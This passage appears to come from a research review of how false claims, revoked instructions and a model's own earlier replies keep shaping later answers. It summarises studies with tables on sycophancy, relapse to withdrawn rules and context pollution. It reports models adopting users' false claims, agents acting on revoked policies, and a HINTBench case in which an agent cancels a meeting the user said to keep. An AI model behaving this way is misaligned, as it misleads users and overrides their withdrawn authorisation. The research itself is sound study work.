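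On TruthfulQA, the pressure raised the probability almost as much for the same model, to 0.926, but it then fell to 0.107, only 0.011 above the baseline. That difference could be due to chance. The average difference is small partly because answers changed in both directions. Compared with the clean context, the model's answers went from right to wrong on 10.2% of the questions and from wrong to right on 6.8%.

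| Model | Gap on TruthfulQA | Gap on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.499 | 0.634 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.011 | 0.262 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.037 | 0.272 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.247 | 0.659 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.058 | 0.182 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.481 | 0.734 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.009 | 0.274 |

Every model had a larger gap on MMLU-Pro. One likely reason is that they all answered fewer than half of those questions correctly in the clean context, so they often had no firm answer to return to. The two smallest models did badly on both benchmarks, but size otherwise explains little. Qwen2.5-14B did no better than the 7B version, and Mistral-7B did much worse than the other models of similar size.

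### What restored the original behaviour

Shnaidman then compared the reset instruction with seven other ways of repairing the conversation.

| Repair | What the model receives | Pairs restored |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reset | full history, then a request to ignore the user's preference | 2 of 14 |
| User retraction | full history, then the user's admission of being wrong | 2 of 14 |
| System reset | full history, with a warning about the user's claims in the developer's instructions | 2 of 14 |
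| Self-verification | full history, then a request to check the answer internally | 3 of 14 |
| Neutral summary | a note that some options were discussed and no claim counts as verified | 11 of 14 |
| Factual reconstruction | the question, with a note that the user's claims are excluded | 12 of 14 |
| Truncation | only the final reset message with the question | 14 of 14 |
| Deletion | only the question | 14 of 14 |

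A pair counts as restored only if it passes every part of Shnaidman's strict rule, which includes limits of 0.025 on the average gap and 0.010 on the fall in accuracy. A pair can therefore fail even when its gap is very small. Qwen2.5-7B fails on TruthfulQA because its accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.666. In 11 of the 14 pairs, however, the gap after the ordinary reset exceeded 0.025, which was enough to fail the rule.

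The count of two for the ordinary reset does not quite fit the rule as Shnaidman states it. Apart from those 11 pairs and Qwen2.5-7B, only Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA remain, and Llama's gap of −0.058 is also outside the limit. The count would fit if negative gaps also passed. The difference is one pair, so it hardly affects the comparison with the other repairs.

Two of the results in the table are weaker evidence than they seem. Deletion was guaranteed a perfect score because it gives the model exactly the same text as the clean baseline. Truncation is a slightly more demanding test, since its wording differs from the baseline's. The self-verification result is little guide to how models behave when they reason before answering. Shnaidman asked only for a letter and measured the probabilities at that point, so the model had no chance to write out a check.

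The neutral summary and the reconstruction don't contain the user's claim either, so their few failures must have some other cause, such as the changed wording around the question. The successful repairs are thus the ones that remove the claim from the context. The claim remains there whether the user admits the mistake or only asks the model to ignore it.

### How much of the history has to go

Shnaidman tested which messages mattered by removing them step by step in five pairs with large gaps, always keeping the final reset instruction. The average gap was 0.462 with the full history and 0.408 without the strongest message. With only the mildest message left, a tentative suggestion that the user later told the model to ignore, the gap was still 0.278, or 60% of the full gap. It fell to 0.001 once all the pressuring messages were removed. These pairs were among the worst, so the figures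 show how the gap changes as messages are removed, but not how large it typically is.

The length of the conversation does not explain the effect. After an equally long conversation with neutral reminders to be factual, the average gap across all 14 pairs was −0.007. Another set of controls included the wrong answer but no argument for it.

| What came before the reset instruction | Average gap |
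|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.002 |
| A remark that some people mention this answer | 0.165 |
| A statement that the answer is unsupported or incorrect | 0.072 |
| A quotation from an earlier user, with a warning that it is not evidence | 0.046 |
| Three rounds of pressure | 0.303 |

Shnaidman rightly concludes that merely mentioning the wrong answer cannot explain the effect of pressure, but a neutral mention still produced a gap more than half as large. The conditions also differ in several ways. The controls include one mention of the wrong answer, and the model replies that it will stick to the facts. In the pressure condition, the user names the answer three times and the model may endorse it. Shnaidman did not separate the user's influence from that of the model's own replies.

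A warning that accompanies the false claim seems to work better than a correction that follows it. *Knowledge After Collapse* supports this with conversations in which two models had already adopted a false answer. The models repeated that answer in 70 of 167 cases when the user's claims were left as assertions in the history, but in only 13 when the researchers rewrote the claims as unverified quotations.

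The influence also follows the answer's content, not just its letter. Shnaidman shuffled the answer letters after the pressure and asked Qwen2.5-1.5B again. The model chose the answer's old letter about as often as chance would predict, but it still chose the text the user had argued for on 55% of TruthfulQA questions and 60% of MMLU-Pro questions. Without shuffling, the rates were 73% and 81%, so a matching letter may have added to the effect.

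### Evidence that contains the answer

In one condition, Shnaidman kept the whole history but added a block marked "Trusted evidence" to the reset instruction. Average accuracy rose from 0.368 with the ordinary reset to 0.929. The probability of the user's wrong answer fell from 0.404 to 0.045, which is below the clean baseline.

A false claim can therefore lose nearly all its influence while it remains in the context. But this result is an upper bound on the effect of evidence, because a program wrote the evidence from the benchmark's correct answers. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy with the evidence was 0.903, while the best of the seven models reached 0.456 in the clean context, so the evidence gave the models correct answers they had not known, in addition to restoring what they knew.

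Ordinary evidence is less dependable. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) studied mistakes that four open-weight models made without any pressure and repeated when asked again. Tran showed each model a sentence that a search program had found in documents about the question. Sentences that contained the correct answer fixed 67% to 76% of the mistakes, while those without it fixed at most 12%. Sentences without the answer also led the models to change as many as 70% of their correct answers to wrong ones. In real use, the answer isn't known in advance, so it is hard to tell which kind of sentence a search has found.

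Tran's mistakes also differ from Shnaidman's in that starting a new conversation fixed almost none of them. The conversation had not caused them, and deleting it helps only if the model would have answered correctly without it.

### Do models agree in order to please?

Sycophancy is commonly explained as approval-seeking that models learn from training on human ratings. The gaps Shnaidman measured suggest that something else is also involved. If approval-seeking were the whole explanation, a withdrawal should work very well, because a user who has disowned a claim gains nothing from hearing it repeated.

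Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models treat a user's claim as information and give it too much weight. They tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models on MMLU-Pro questions, adding a claim in favour of a wrong answer. All four models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from an expert or reference work than when it came from the user. They also adopted it about as often when told that the user would read their response as when told that only an independent grader would. If the errors came mainly from a tendency to please the user, the models should have agreed less often when only the grader would read the response.

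Shapira and colleagues' account explains how a user's false claim gets into the answer, but it does not by itself predict that the claim will keep influencing the model after the user withdraws it. Their experiments did not include withdrawals. A user who admits to being wrong has taken back the only evidence for the claim, so a model that weighed evidence properly would answer as if the claim had never been made. Any lasting influence more likely depends on the model's stored states for the claim and the text after it, which a withdrawal leaves in place.

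A model that is hard to mislead may also be hard to correct. On a set of questions where half the suggestions were true, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, while Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates rose to 27% and 98%. Instructions against sycophancy lowered adoption of both true and false suggestions. A low rate of sycophancy therefore does not guarantee that a model will respond well when the user withdraws a claim.

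Sycophancy may also carry over from one question to the next. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, had three open-weight models answer a series of related questions while the user suggested wrong answers. The models gave in 25% of the time if they had given in on the previous question, and 11% of the time if they had not. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed broadly similar patterns. But neighbouring questions were similar by design, so a model that was uncertain about one was probably uncertain about the next, which could explain some of the difference. If sycophancy does carry over, withdrawing one claim would not necessarily stop the model from giving in to later ones.

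### Newer models and written answers

The models Shnaidman tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest has 14 billion parameters. They also had to answer by picking a letter, whereas an assistant can explain, hedge or ask a question. With open-ended answers, Shnaidman found weaker effects that varied more between models.

*Knowledge After Collapse* comes closest to a replication with newer models and written answers. The researchers used only questions that a model answered correctly under two different wordings of the question. A simulated user then argued for a false answer in up to four messages. The researchers saved the conversation as soon as the model adopted the false answer, so they could continue it from that point in several ways. In the comparisons of edited histories, the correction was the reset instruction to disregard any prior claims, and the user never admitted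 a mistake.

The effect was large in one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. With the full history, it answered correctly in 16 of 46 saved conversations. When the researchers replaced the history with the original question and a neutral reply, it answered correctly in 42 of the 46. The Qwen and DeepSeek models in the same test showed no reliable difference. The full-history figure for Llama is also unstable. An earlier run gave 7 correct answers, although the runs differed only in technical details such as the random seeds and the output format.

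The written answers also show that a model can stop giving the right answer without adopting the false one. In an earlier run with five models, 58 of 126 answers were not correct after the instruction to disregard prior claims. Only 20 of these clearly endorsed the false answer, while 36 hedged or declined to commit. A multiple-choice test would have recorded this uncertainty as a preference for one option.

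The researchers also tested six larger models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, through online services. These models adopted the false answer on only 4% to 22% of the questions they had answered correctly, which gave 87 conversations. When asked again with the history in place, they were right in 79 of these, compared with 75 in a fresh context, so there was almost nothing left for a correction to undo. However, both figures depend on how the user argues. In three of the smaller models, twelve other wordings of the pressure lowered the adoption rate by 13 to 29 percentage points on average.

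Anthropic has tested a different kind of recovery by having newer Claude models continue conversations that older ones had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of cases and Opus 4.1 in 36%. The results fit the impression that newer models are less influenced by earlier turns, although the test does not measure factual claims and the user withdraws nothing.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) include conversations in which a user withdraws a false claim. A simulated user holds a mistaken view about a scientific or moral question, and the assistant, apparently GPT-5.2, disagrees throughout. In one version the user persists, and in the other the user admits the error and states the right view. The model then answers a test question on the same issue. Bensal and colleagues count how often the model answers correctly without the conversation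 but gives the answer that fits the user's mistake after it.

| What the model can read (moral questions) | User persists | User withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| Notes made by Mem0 | 42.1% | 6.9% |
| Notes made by MemOS | 31.0% | 5.8% |
| Notes made by Zep | 15.7% | 6.3% |

Without any conversation, repeated runs of GPT-5.2 produced such switches about 1% of the time, so the mistaken view had no measurable effect after the user withdrew it when the model had the full conversation in its context. This was an easy case, because the mistaken view already had little influence, the assistant had argued against it, and the user supplied the right view. A harder test would be one where the assistant agrees with the mistaken view and the user then withdraws it without supplying the right one.

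The memory systems Mem0, MemOS and Zep extract short notes from a conversation and show them to the model in later ones. With these systems, withdrawing a false claim removed most of its influence but left the rate about five or six percentage points above the baseline. Bensal and colleagues found that the notes often record the user's opinion and omit the assistant's objections. A claim that does little harm in the original conversation can therefore do more harm later, when the model reads only the notes.

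## Instructions that are revoked but still followed

Users withdraw instructions as well as claims. In Zhu's audit_log example, the assistant keeps defining a function after the user has told it to stop. The model can't check the old instruction against what it learned in training, as it might with a false claim. Only the later message shows that the instruction no longer applies.

### Checking for relapse with a program

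To detect relapse, Zhu used rules that a program can check exactly. Each one asks the model to define an extra function with a particular name, which may be empty. The program looks in the model's code for a definition of the revoked function and checks that no current rule asks for it. Then

relapse rate = answers that define the revoked function / all answers with readable code

Since the clean baseline for such a function should be close to zero, the relapse rate is a fair measure of residual influence.

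Zhu also labelled 182 outputs by hand without seeing the program's verdicts. The labels differed from the verdicts in four cases, each time because Zhu had overlooked a function that was marked as removed in a comment. One published output defines the revoked function helper_check with the comment "This was removed as per the latest instruction".

### More rules, more relapses

The experiment used 67 short Python problems. For each one, scripted user messages in Chinese set the problem and then asked for two, five or eight extra functions, one per message. A later message cancelled only the second request. The model then wrote a single answer. Unlike the assistant in the audit_log story, it had not written the cancelled function in any earlier reply, so copying from its own work can't explain why it still included the function in some answers.

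The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, relapsed.

| Extra functions requested | Cancelled straight away | Cancelled after unrelated messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.238 |
| 8 | 0.304 | 0.403 |

The model satisfied about 98% of the rules still in force, so it wasn't losing track of instructions in general. With eight requests, the correct answer defines seven functions and leaves out one. A model that defined every function the user had named would obey all the current rules and relapse every time. The requests are also nearly identical in form, so adding more of them strengthens the pattern the model has to break. Zhu did not vary the number of rules and their similarity separately, so a conversation with eight unrelated rules might produce fewer relapses.

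Relapse was more common when unrelated messages came between the requests and the cancellation. Messages after the cancellation made no detectable difference. The relapse rate was 23% immediately after the cancellation and stayed about the same over the next eight turns.

Zhu found no relapses in two stronger models, Qwen3-Max (600 answers) and Kimi K2.7 Code (594 answers). A model that relapsed 0.5% of the time would have about a 5% chance of showing no relapses in 600 answers, so the true rates on these tasks are probably below 0.5%. But empty functions are an easy test for a strong model, and the result may not hold for rules that are harder to keep apart.

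### Replacing the conversation or adding a reminder

Zhu's most effective remedy was to replace the history of edits with a compiled specification, which states only the rules now in force. A program records every rule, removes the revoked ones and writes out the task with a numbered list of the rest. The model receives this specification and none of the original messages. With this remedy, Qwen3-8B did not relapse in any of 2,968 answers.

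This is expected because the name of the revoked function no longer appears in the context. The compiled text is close to a clean baseline, as the conversation was after Shnaidman deleted a false claim from it. The difficulty in practice is knowing which rules are current. Zhu generated the conversations from scripts, so the program had the correct list, but real users often leave it unclear whether a new request replaces an old one.

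Zhu also compared compilation with letting the model try again after a failed check, giving each method the same limits on text and attempts. The relapse rate was 0.250 when the checker had no information about the revocation and zero with compilation. In matched runs, compilation reduced relapse by 0.192 relative to this checker (95% confidence interval 0.134 to 0.251). When the checker had information about the revocation and reported relapses to the model, the rate was 0.025. Most of the benefit therefore came from detecting relapses, which does not require removing the conversation.

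A further experiment tested whether a one-sentence reminder could help while the conversation stayed in the context.

| What Qwen3-8B received | Relapse rate |
|---|---|
| The conversation, including the revocation | 0.135 |
| The same, with an irrelevant note about document numbering | 0.140 |
| The same, with a reminder that the user had revoked the rule | 0.087 |
| The same, with a reminder to define only the functions still required | 0.047 |
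| A compiled specification instead of the conversation | 0.000 |

The plain reminder removed about a third of the relapses in this experiment. The evidence for this reduction is borderline (p = 0.041, or 0.083 on a stricter test), although the plain reminder also did better than the irrelevant note. The reminder that told the model what to do instead removed about two thirds, but Zhu treats the difference between the two reminders as exploratory. With compilation, the program could not read the code in 6% of the answers, compared with 0.2% for the original conversation. Even if all the unreadable answers had been relapses, compilation would still have done better.

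### Knowing the rules without following them

A model might return to a withdrawn rule because it has lost track of which rules apply. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tested this by training models to keep a list of the current and withdrawn rules. Over four to eight turns, users add, change and withdraw rules about the form of the text, such as "no commas", a word limit or a fixed closing phrase. No more than three rules are in force at once. The model replies at every turn, so its earlier replies stay in the context.

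Varshney and Yadav measure relapse as the share of withdrawn rules that a reply still satisfies. Withdrawn rules include old versions of rules that the user changed, as well as rules that the user revoked. Because a reply can satisfy a withdrawn rule by accident, they left out rules that more than 10% of ordinary replies satisfied, such as avoiding the word "very". The remaining rules had accidental rates below 5%, but these could be higher when another rule forces the reply to be short. A ten-word reply, for example, often has no commas anyway, so part of the measured relapse may be coincidence.

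Before any training, Llama-3.1-8B satisfied 79% of the rules in force and 11% of the withdrawn ones. When Varshney and Yadav instructed it to write out the current and withdrawn rules before each reply, it satisfied 59% of the current rules and 16% of the withdrawn ones. Only 0.3% of the lists it wrote matched the true state of the conversation, and the list of withdrawn rules was always empty. Because the model almost never produced a correct list, the experiment leaves open whether a correct one would help.

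The training was meant to make the model's lists correct. The model first practised on conversations in which a program tracked the current rules, then generated its own examples. Varshney and Yadav kept only the examples with an exactly correct list, a reply that obeyed every current rule and no relapse. After training, the model's lists were exactly right in 92% of turns on familiar kinds of rules, but relapse on these rules rose from 0.110 to 0.258. It also rose, from 0.130 to 0.246, on a held-out set of conversations where a third of the rule types had not appeared in training.

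The model could therefore state that a rule no longer applied and still follow it. The evidence for this is stronger for familiar rules. On the held-out set, only 51% of the lists were exactly right, so wrong lists may have caused some of the relapses. Relapse also rose after training without lists, and even after training on single requests in which no rule was withdrawn (from 0.130 to 0.164). Varshney and Yadav conclude that making a model more obedient also makes it more likely to obey rules that no longer apply. Their training examples contained no detected relapses, but nothing in the examples indicated to the model that relapsing was wrong.

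### Training against relapse

Varshney and Yadav supplied that lesson through preference training, which makes a model more likely to give one reply and less likely to give another. Most training pairs contrasted a reply in which the model had relapsed with an acceptable reply to the same conversation. In about 30% of pairs, the unacceptable reply broke a current rule instead. Training on 931 pairs took 17 minutes.

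| Llama-3.1-8B | Relapse, familiar rules | Relapse, held-out conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| After training to track rules | 0.258 | 0.246 |
| After preference training as well | 0.042 | 0.094 |

The accuracy of the model's lists barely changed, so the model had learned to act on them better. Two controls support this explanation. When Varshney and Yadav randomly swapped half of the labels marking which reply was better, relapse on the held-out set stayed at 0.242. When they used only pairs about breaking current rules, relapse rose to 0.284.

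The evidence for improvement over the untrained model is weaker than the evidence for improvement over the intermediate one. A second training run with Llama reduced relapse from 0.124 to 0.097, a difference that could be due to chance. In Qwen2.5-7B, relapse fell from 0.230 to 0.144, a statistically clear reduction. The training also made Llama worse at following other instructions. Its score on a standard test of single requests fell from 72.5% to 66.0%. Averaging the parameters of the trained and untrained models recovered most of this loss, but relapse returned to about its original level.

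Yang (2026), in *When Instructions Change*, used a similar idea to train three Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models write down the current rules before answering and receive a reward for the answer of the form

reward = share of current rules satisfied − λ × share of withdrawn rules still followed

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Yang applies the penalty only to rules whose effect is visible in the text. If a user withdraws "do not use the first person", a reply without "I" is no evidence that the model is still following the rule. Such rules made up 38% of the lapsed rules in Yang's data, so accidental compliance is a practical problem for anyone who measures relapse.

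The trained models did better on all five of Yang's tests. Before training, the share of turns in which Qwen3-32B obeyed every current rule fell by 32.5 percentage points over 30-turn conversations in which users added and replaced rules. After training, it fell by only 3 points. But this measures obedience to current rules, and Yang does not report relapse separately. Better obedience doesn't always mean less relapse, since the first round of training in Varshney and Yadav's experiment improved obedience but made relapse worse.

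### Does naming a withdrawn rule make it worse?

Varshney and Yadav also gave the untrained Llama model a correct list of rules before every user message. When the list contained only the current rules, relapse on the held-out set was 0.148, close to the 0.130 without a list. When the list also included the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading, relapse rose to 0.380. They conclude that any prominent mention of a withdrawn rule, even a negative one, makes an 8B model more likely to follow it. Psychologists had a similar worry about corrections that repeat a falsehood.

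Zhu's results contradict this as a general claim, because both helpful reminders named the revoked function. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

| | Zhu's reminder | Varshney and Yadav's list |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | says that the user revoked an earlier requirement | puts the rule under "do not follow" |
| Withdrawn rules named | one | all those withdrawn so far |
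| How often | once | before every user message |
| Kind of rule | define a particular function | write in a particular form |
| Model's earlier replies | none | all remain in the context |
| Model | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |

The wording may matter because a rule such as "no commas" under the heading "do not follow" is a double negative. If the model misses the heading, it will do the opposite of what the user wants. Zhu's sentence keeps the old requirement and its cancellation together. The number of times the old rules are mentioned is at least as plausible an explanation. Zhu's script added one sentence about one function, while Varshney and Yadav's list grew with each withdrawal and repeated the old rules throughout the conversation.

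Their own trained models also provide evidence against the general claim that naming withdrawn rules is harmful. After the first stage of training, a model that included the withdrawn rules in the list it wrote relapsed at a rate of 0.254, compared with 0.276 for a model trained to list only current rules. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that mentioning the withdrawn rules did harm.

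Research on forbidden words suggests that naming a word in a prohibition can make the word either more or less likely. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined cases where a model used a word it had been told to avoid. In just over a quarter of these failures, the prohibition had made the word more likely. In another 40%, it had made the word substantially less likely, but not enough to prevent its use. Forbidding a word differs slightly from revoking a rule, because a user who withdraws a rule usually no longer cares whether the model happens to do what the rule required.

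The position of a message could matter too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent whose instructions told it to read a file, even when it had no tools to do so. Adding an exception below the original instruction fixed two of four failing cases. All four were fixed when the exception was moved above that instruction and reworded to say that it took priority over any instruction to retrieve files. Because the wording and position changed together, and there were only four cases, it is unclear which change helped.

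An experiment could settle the disagreement by testing both kinds of message on the same model and conversations, independently varying the wording, the number of withdrawn rules and how often the message names them. Some messages should also withdraw rules that the user never imposed. If a model starts avoiding commas after reading "do not follow: no commas" in a conversation where nobody had asked it to avoid them, the mention alone is enough to cause the behaviour. If it does so only when the rule was once in force, the list must be making the model follow the earlier instruction again.

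The two studies also seem to disagree about whether listing only the current rules helps. It eliminated relapse in Zhu's study but did almost nothing in Varshney and Yadav's. This conflict is easier to explain, because Zhu's list replaced the conversation, while Varshney and Yadav's was added to it, leaving the old rules and the replies that complied with them in the context.

### Stronger models and changing tasks

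More capable models also lose accuracy when users change their minds, although Zhu's results might suggest that revoked instructions are a problem only for small models. Relapse explains only part of this loss. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 125 tasks in coding, mathematics, databases and other fields. Each task appeared either as a single complete request or as a conversation that reached the same request after additions, replacements and withdrawals. With the most changes, the share of tasks solved completely fell from 59% to 18% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 61% to 22% for GPT-5.4.

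The average score was 0.469 when the request kept changing, compared with 0.734 in conversations of the same length where the user gave the full request at the start and changed nothing, so length does not explain the drop. But in the conversations with changes, the user also revealed the task bit by bit, so the model had to piece it together as well as discard what was out of date. Zhang, Cao and colleagues inspected the outputs and found that models often correctly left out a requirement the user had deleted. In tool-calling tasks, a common mistake was to put a new value in the wrong field.

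Qwen3.5-122B also received the exact final requirements while the earlier conversation remained in its context. Its average score rose from 0.367 to 0.549, still well below the 0.778 it achieved when it received only the complete request. Stating the current task correctly therefore helped this model, which is much larger than Llama-3.1-8B, but the earlier conversation still lowered its score.

*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on web tasks, such as finding a flight, while the user revised the requirements. Replacing a requirement did not consistently lower performance. On the simpler tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 satisfied an average of 86% of the requirements when the user only added some, and 70% when the user also replaced some. On the longer tasks, the figures were 48% and 57%, respectively. These were different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it gives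 little support to the idea that outdated requirements are the main difficulty for current web agents.

The same study tested several ways of handling a revision with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Rewriting all the instructions so far as one updated request, while keeping the open web pages and the record of the agent's actions, raised the average score from 0.647 to 0.718. Rewriting the instructions and also clearing that record gave 0.663. For an agent in the middle of a task, rewriting the instructions therefore seems to work better when the agent keeps the history of its work.

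### When the revocation does not get through

A model may also disregard a revocation because it does not treat the message as genuine. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) tested models that received updates while reasoning about a problem. Even when told in advance to expect updates, the models often treated them as possibly incorrect and continued with the original problem. The researchers then added a sentence, written as if by the model, confirming that the update came from the user. If an old instruction persists for this reason, repeating the current rules would not fix the problem.

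Software around the model can cause a similar failure. Some agents store rules in an external memory and search it when they need them. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five such systems and found that none enforced revocation in every case. Ordinary searches returned policies marked as revoked, and agents acted on them, sometimes despite an explicit prohibition in their instructions. Filtering out revoked policies before they reached the agent reduced the problem. Like compilation, this keeps the old rule out of the context.

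The consequences are more serious when an agent acts on a withdrawn request than when it adds an empty function. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds a team meeting in a user's calendar and asks whether to cancel it. The user says yes, but adds in the same message that the meeting is with an external partner and tells the agent not to cancel it. The agent cancels the meeting anyway.

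This case illustrates the failure but can't show how often it happens. Wang and colleagues used a model to generate the record of the agent's actions, and inserted the mistake to test whether other models could find it. The approval and its withdrawal also arrived together, so the agent did not have to keep track of the change over several turns. In the full set of invented cases, GPT-5.5 identified 55% of the steps where an agent went beyond what the user had authorised, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified 60%.

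## The model's own earlier answers and actions

When a user corrects a message, the assistant's replies to that message also stay in the context. If a meeting moves from Thursday to Monday, the context still contains the assistant's promise to have the slides ready by Wednesday, which nobody has withdrawn. Shnaidman's tests did not separate the influence of these replies from that of the user's own messages.

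An earlier reply can continue to influence the conversation as a commitment, when it settles details such as a deadline or a program's structure and later replies build on them. It can also act as an example, because the assistant's past behaviour in the conversation makes similar behaviour more likely. Both effects can occur even if the earlier reply was wrong.

### Answering too early

Models often commit to an answer before they have the whole task. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split about 600 tasks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal the pieces over several turns. In one task, the user asks how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The model could attempt an answer at any point, and only its best attempt counted.

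All 15 models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse on every kind of task when it was spread over several messages than when they received it in one. Their scores fell by an average of 39%, a figure that also appears in Laban and colleagues' 2026 conference version. (Both versions also mention a fall from 90% to 65%, which would be a loss of only 28%, but the individual models' scores support 39%.) Stronger models lost about as much as weaker ones, and the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

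Models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their original score, so splitting the tasks did not remove information. Conversations with several turns don't always lower performance. In a translation task where each turn added two sentences and the earlier translations remained correct, neither of the two models tested did noticeably worse. Performance seems to drop when new information changes what the answer should be.

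Laban and colleagues attribute much of the loss to premature answers. In the programming and mathematics tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. They argue that an early attempt contains guesses about details the user has not yet given, and that the model later treats these guesses as part of the task. But this is only a correlation, and the design may exaggerate it. A conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly, so a correct first answer may have counted as late because no more turns followed.

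The length of the answers is better evidence that old guesses remain in later answers. When a model eventually wrote a correct program, the program was 27% longer on average than a correct one written from the complete request. Correct database queries were 14% longer.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the models can do the tasks, and attributes the loss to a gap between what users intend and what models understand. This is compatible with the explanation that models answer too early, since a model that does so has usually misjudged what the user still has to say. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the problem by training models with rewards for abstaining as well as for accuracy.

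Laban and colleagues also tested a correction. After revealing the last piece, the user told the model that its earlier solutions were wrong, restated every requirement and asked it to try again. In another version, each message repeated all the pieces revealed so far.

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
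| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a correction restating everything | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The correction closed about half of the gap to the first row, which is the closest to a clean baseline because the wording of the pieces is the same. GPT-4o still scored 14 points below this baseline and GPT-4o-mini 18 points below, even though they had several attempts and the baseline allowed only one. The shortfall could come from the models' own wrong answers or from the scattered user messages around them.

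### Removing the model's replies

Researchers can separate these influences by removing the model's replies and keeping the user's messages. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* with 103 of the mathematics problems, replacing each reply with a short placeholder. Accuracy partly recovered, so the replies account for some of the loss but apparently not all of it. In one problem that models could now solve, Huang and colleagues found that a detail invented in an early reply had carried through several turns. In another, flawed reasoning from earlier turns had led the model to conclude that the problem was impossible.

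They also took 350 real conversations and had four models, the strongest of them GPT-5.2, write replies given different amounts of the history. GPT-5 compared each reply with the one the same model wrote given the full history. The table gives the number of models that did about as well as, or better than, they had with the full history.

| What remained of the earlier conversation | Quality of the reply | Staying on topic |
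|---|---|---|
| User messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the most recent message and reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User messages without any replies | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Removing every reply therefore did some harm in ordinary conversations, even though it helped with the mathematics problems. Users sometimes refer to something the assistant wrote, and the model then needs the earlier reply. In one conversation, a user asks for references and then complains, "The second one is not working." Without the list, the model can't identify which reference the user means. Huang and colleagues classed 36.4% of messages as self-contained, meaning that they don't depend on the history in this way. One-sentence summaries seem a good compromise, because they preserve the gist of a reply while leaving out most of the detail that could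 mislead the model later.

Huang and colleagues call the unwanted influence of earlier replies context pollution. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, found it in 14.3% of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 and at least once in 39% of the conversations. In the most common kind, the model kept to the content or style of an earlier reply after the user had asked for something else. In one example, a user asked for code that groups data with a method called UMAP and later wrote, "use t-SNE instead." The new code changed the method's name but kept a setting that belonged to UMAP, which introduced a bug. When the researchers removed the old reply, the model wrote correct code.

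Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length to check whether long text of any kind would cause such errors. None of the 96 replies they retested still showed pollution. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because unrelated text gives the model no earlier code or false fact to carry over. They also retested only replies that Haiku had already flagged, and some of those might have shown no pollution if GPT-5.2 had simply written them again.

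The replies in these histories came mostly from the original conversations rather than from the tested models. In one of the two collections, those conversations were between people and GPT-4 models. GPT-5.2 still carried over errors from these replies, which suggests that text can have this influence because it appears in the assistant's turns, regardless of who wrote it.

### Taking back an answer unprompted

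If the user doesn't notice a wrong answer, only the model can correct it. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested how often three small models correct their own wrong answers when they have the knowledge to do so. For example, a model might answer "Hillary Clinton" when asked to name a politician born in New York City, but give a different birthplace when asked separately where she was born. Yang and Jia kept only wrong answers that the model contradicted in this way. They then put each answer back after its question and let the model continue writing.

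| Model | Mistakes taken back: people with a given job and birthplace | Mistakes taken back: children of a named parent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Olmo2-7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

The models rarely withdrew a correct answer. Between 77% and 99% of the answers they withdrew were wrong, depending on the model and the questions.

A model might fail to retract a mistake because its internal states represent the answer as correct, or because they represent it as wrong but this does not affect what it writes. Yang and Jia trained probes on right and wrong answers to unrelated questions and applied them to the models' own answers. The probes were poor at identifying which of these answers were right, but much better at predicting which ones the model would retract. When the models answered, their internal states mostly represented their mistakes as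 correct, even though the same models could recognise the mistakes in a separate conversation. Yang and Jia use the term "momentary belief" for what the probes measure.

They then changed this belief directly, a technique known as steering:

v = average state after correct answers − average state after wrong answers

new state = old state ± α × v

where α sets the strength of the change. Subtracting v made the models take back more than 70% of all their answers, right and wrong alike. Adding it reduced withdrawals almost to zero. This is good evidence that the state causes the behaviour, although a model that disowns its correct answers too is no more accurate.

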